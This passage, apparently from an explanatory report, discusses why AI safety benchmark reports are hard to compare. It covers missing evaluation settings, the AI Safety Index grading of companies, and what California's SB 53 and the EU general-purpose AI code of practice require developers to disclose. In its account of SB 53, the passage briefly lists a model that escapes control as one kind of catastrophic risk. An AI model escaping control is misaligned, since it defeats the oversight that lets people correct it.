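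The first results show that readers can rarely carry out the matching step. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could check it against another party's.

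The warning about conflicting scores appears whenever scores differ by more than 5%, whatever the size of the test, so readers still have to work out the uncertainty themselves. If two testers each put 100 random questions to a model that answers 80% of such questions correctly, chance alone will produce a gap of more than five points about a third of the time. Conversely, failure rates of 0.1% and 2% would presumably not trigger the warning, although one is twenty times the other.

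Neither format has become a standard for developer reports. Reuel and colleagues write that most earlier formats remain proposals, and that checklists testers must fill in by hand have seen little use. Their own tool is in operation, and they are working to integrate it with Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. The tool doesn't need developers' cooperation, but it can't recover settings they never published.

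Even complete cards would not make the bank's two results comparable, because the vendors would still have run different tests. The cards would usefully show that the prompts, filters and numbers of attempts differed.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

Some readers would rather have a single grade for each company than compare the reports themselves. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave it a grade from A to F in the domains they knew. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

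Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmark scores, all in the Current Harms domain, which has nine indicators. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. If they had weighted them equally, the benchmark scores would have made up four ninths of that domain's grade and about 7% of the overall grade.

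Most of the other indicators concern the company, including its whistleblower protections, legal structure, plans for extreme risks and position on new laws. Companies also get credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A buyer may reasonably want to know this, but none of it measures how often a model helps a fraudster.

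A developer can rank higher overall than it does in a single domain. Meta came fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it got a D− in Current Harms, where they both got a C−. Even the Current Harms grade combines model behaviour with other matters, such as watermarks, privacy, military contracts and the company's response to past incidents.

A company's grade also can't distinguish between its products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 both come from Anthropic but have very different safeguards. In any case, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before either of them or GPT-6 Astra came out.

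Grades for disclosure and governance indirectly help a reader judge how far to trust a report, because it is harder for a company to publish misleading figures when employees can safely raise concerns and outsiders check the tests. But the Future of Life Institute, which assigns such grades, can't independently verify companies' claims, and it acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Good disclosure can also make a model look worse than one whose developer publishes nothing, because critics can quote a published 4% failure rate.

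### What the law requires developers to publish

Laws could make reports comparable by requiring every developer to run the same tests. California and the European Union now have rules on safety reporting for the most advanced models, but neither requires the same tests.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.

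The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information is enough. Because only summaries are required, a developer could apparently comply without reporting any failure rates.

Catastrophic risk here covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. This would exclude the bank's ordinary scam messages and most failures in conversations about self-harm.

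SB 53 doesn't specify any benchmark, judge or number of attempts. Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match the industry's best practice. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Readers therefore have some reason to trust the figures on that subject, even where they can't compare them.

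The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Enforcement of the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

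Under the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the regulator receives much more than the public. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the model's most serious risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how results differ between model versions and settings. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the model at its full ability, and supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could use this information to carry out most of the matching step.

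The public gets a high-level summary of the results and safeguards, but only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code doesn't prescribe common measures even for the regulator. Evaluations must be at least "state-of-theart", and the code lists question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and several other methods as examples. A company may express its estimate of a risk as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". The drafters considered numerical performance indicators but left them out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which said not to expect any in the final version. The code includes a standard form, but it covers matters such as technical specifications, training data and energy use.

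The code's rules on outside testers may do more to help readers compare vendors. The code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Companies may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with such access to two vendors' models could give the same prompts to both versions of each model and publish the results side by side.
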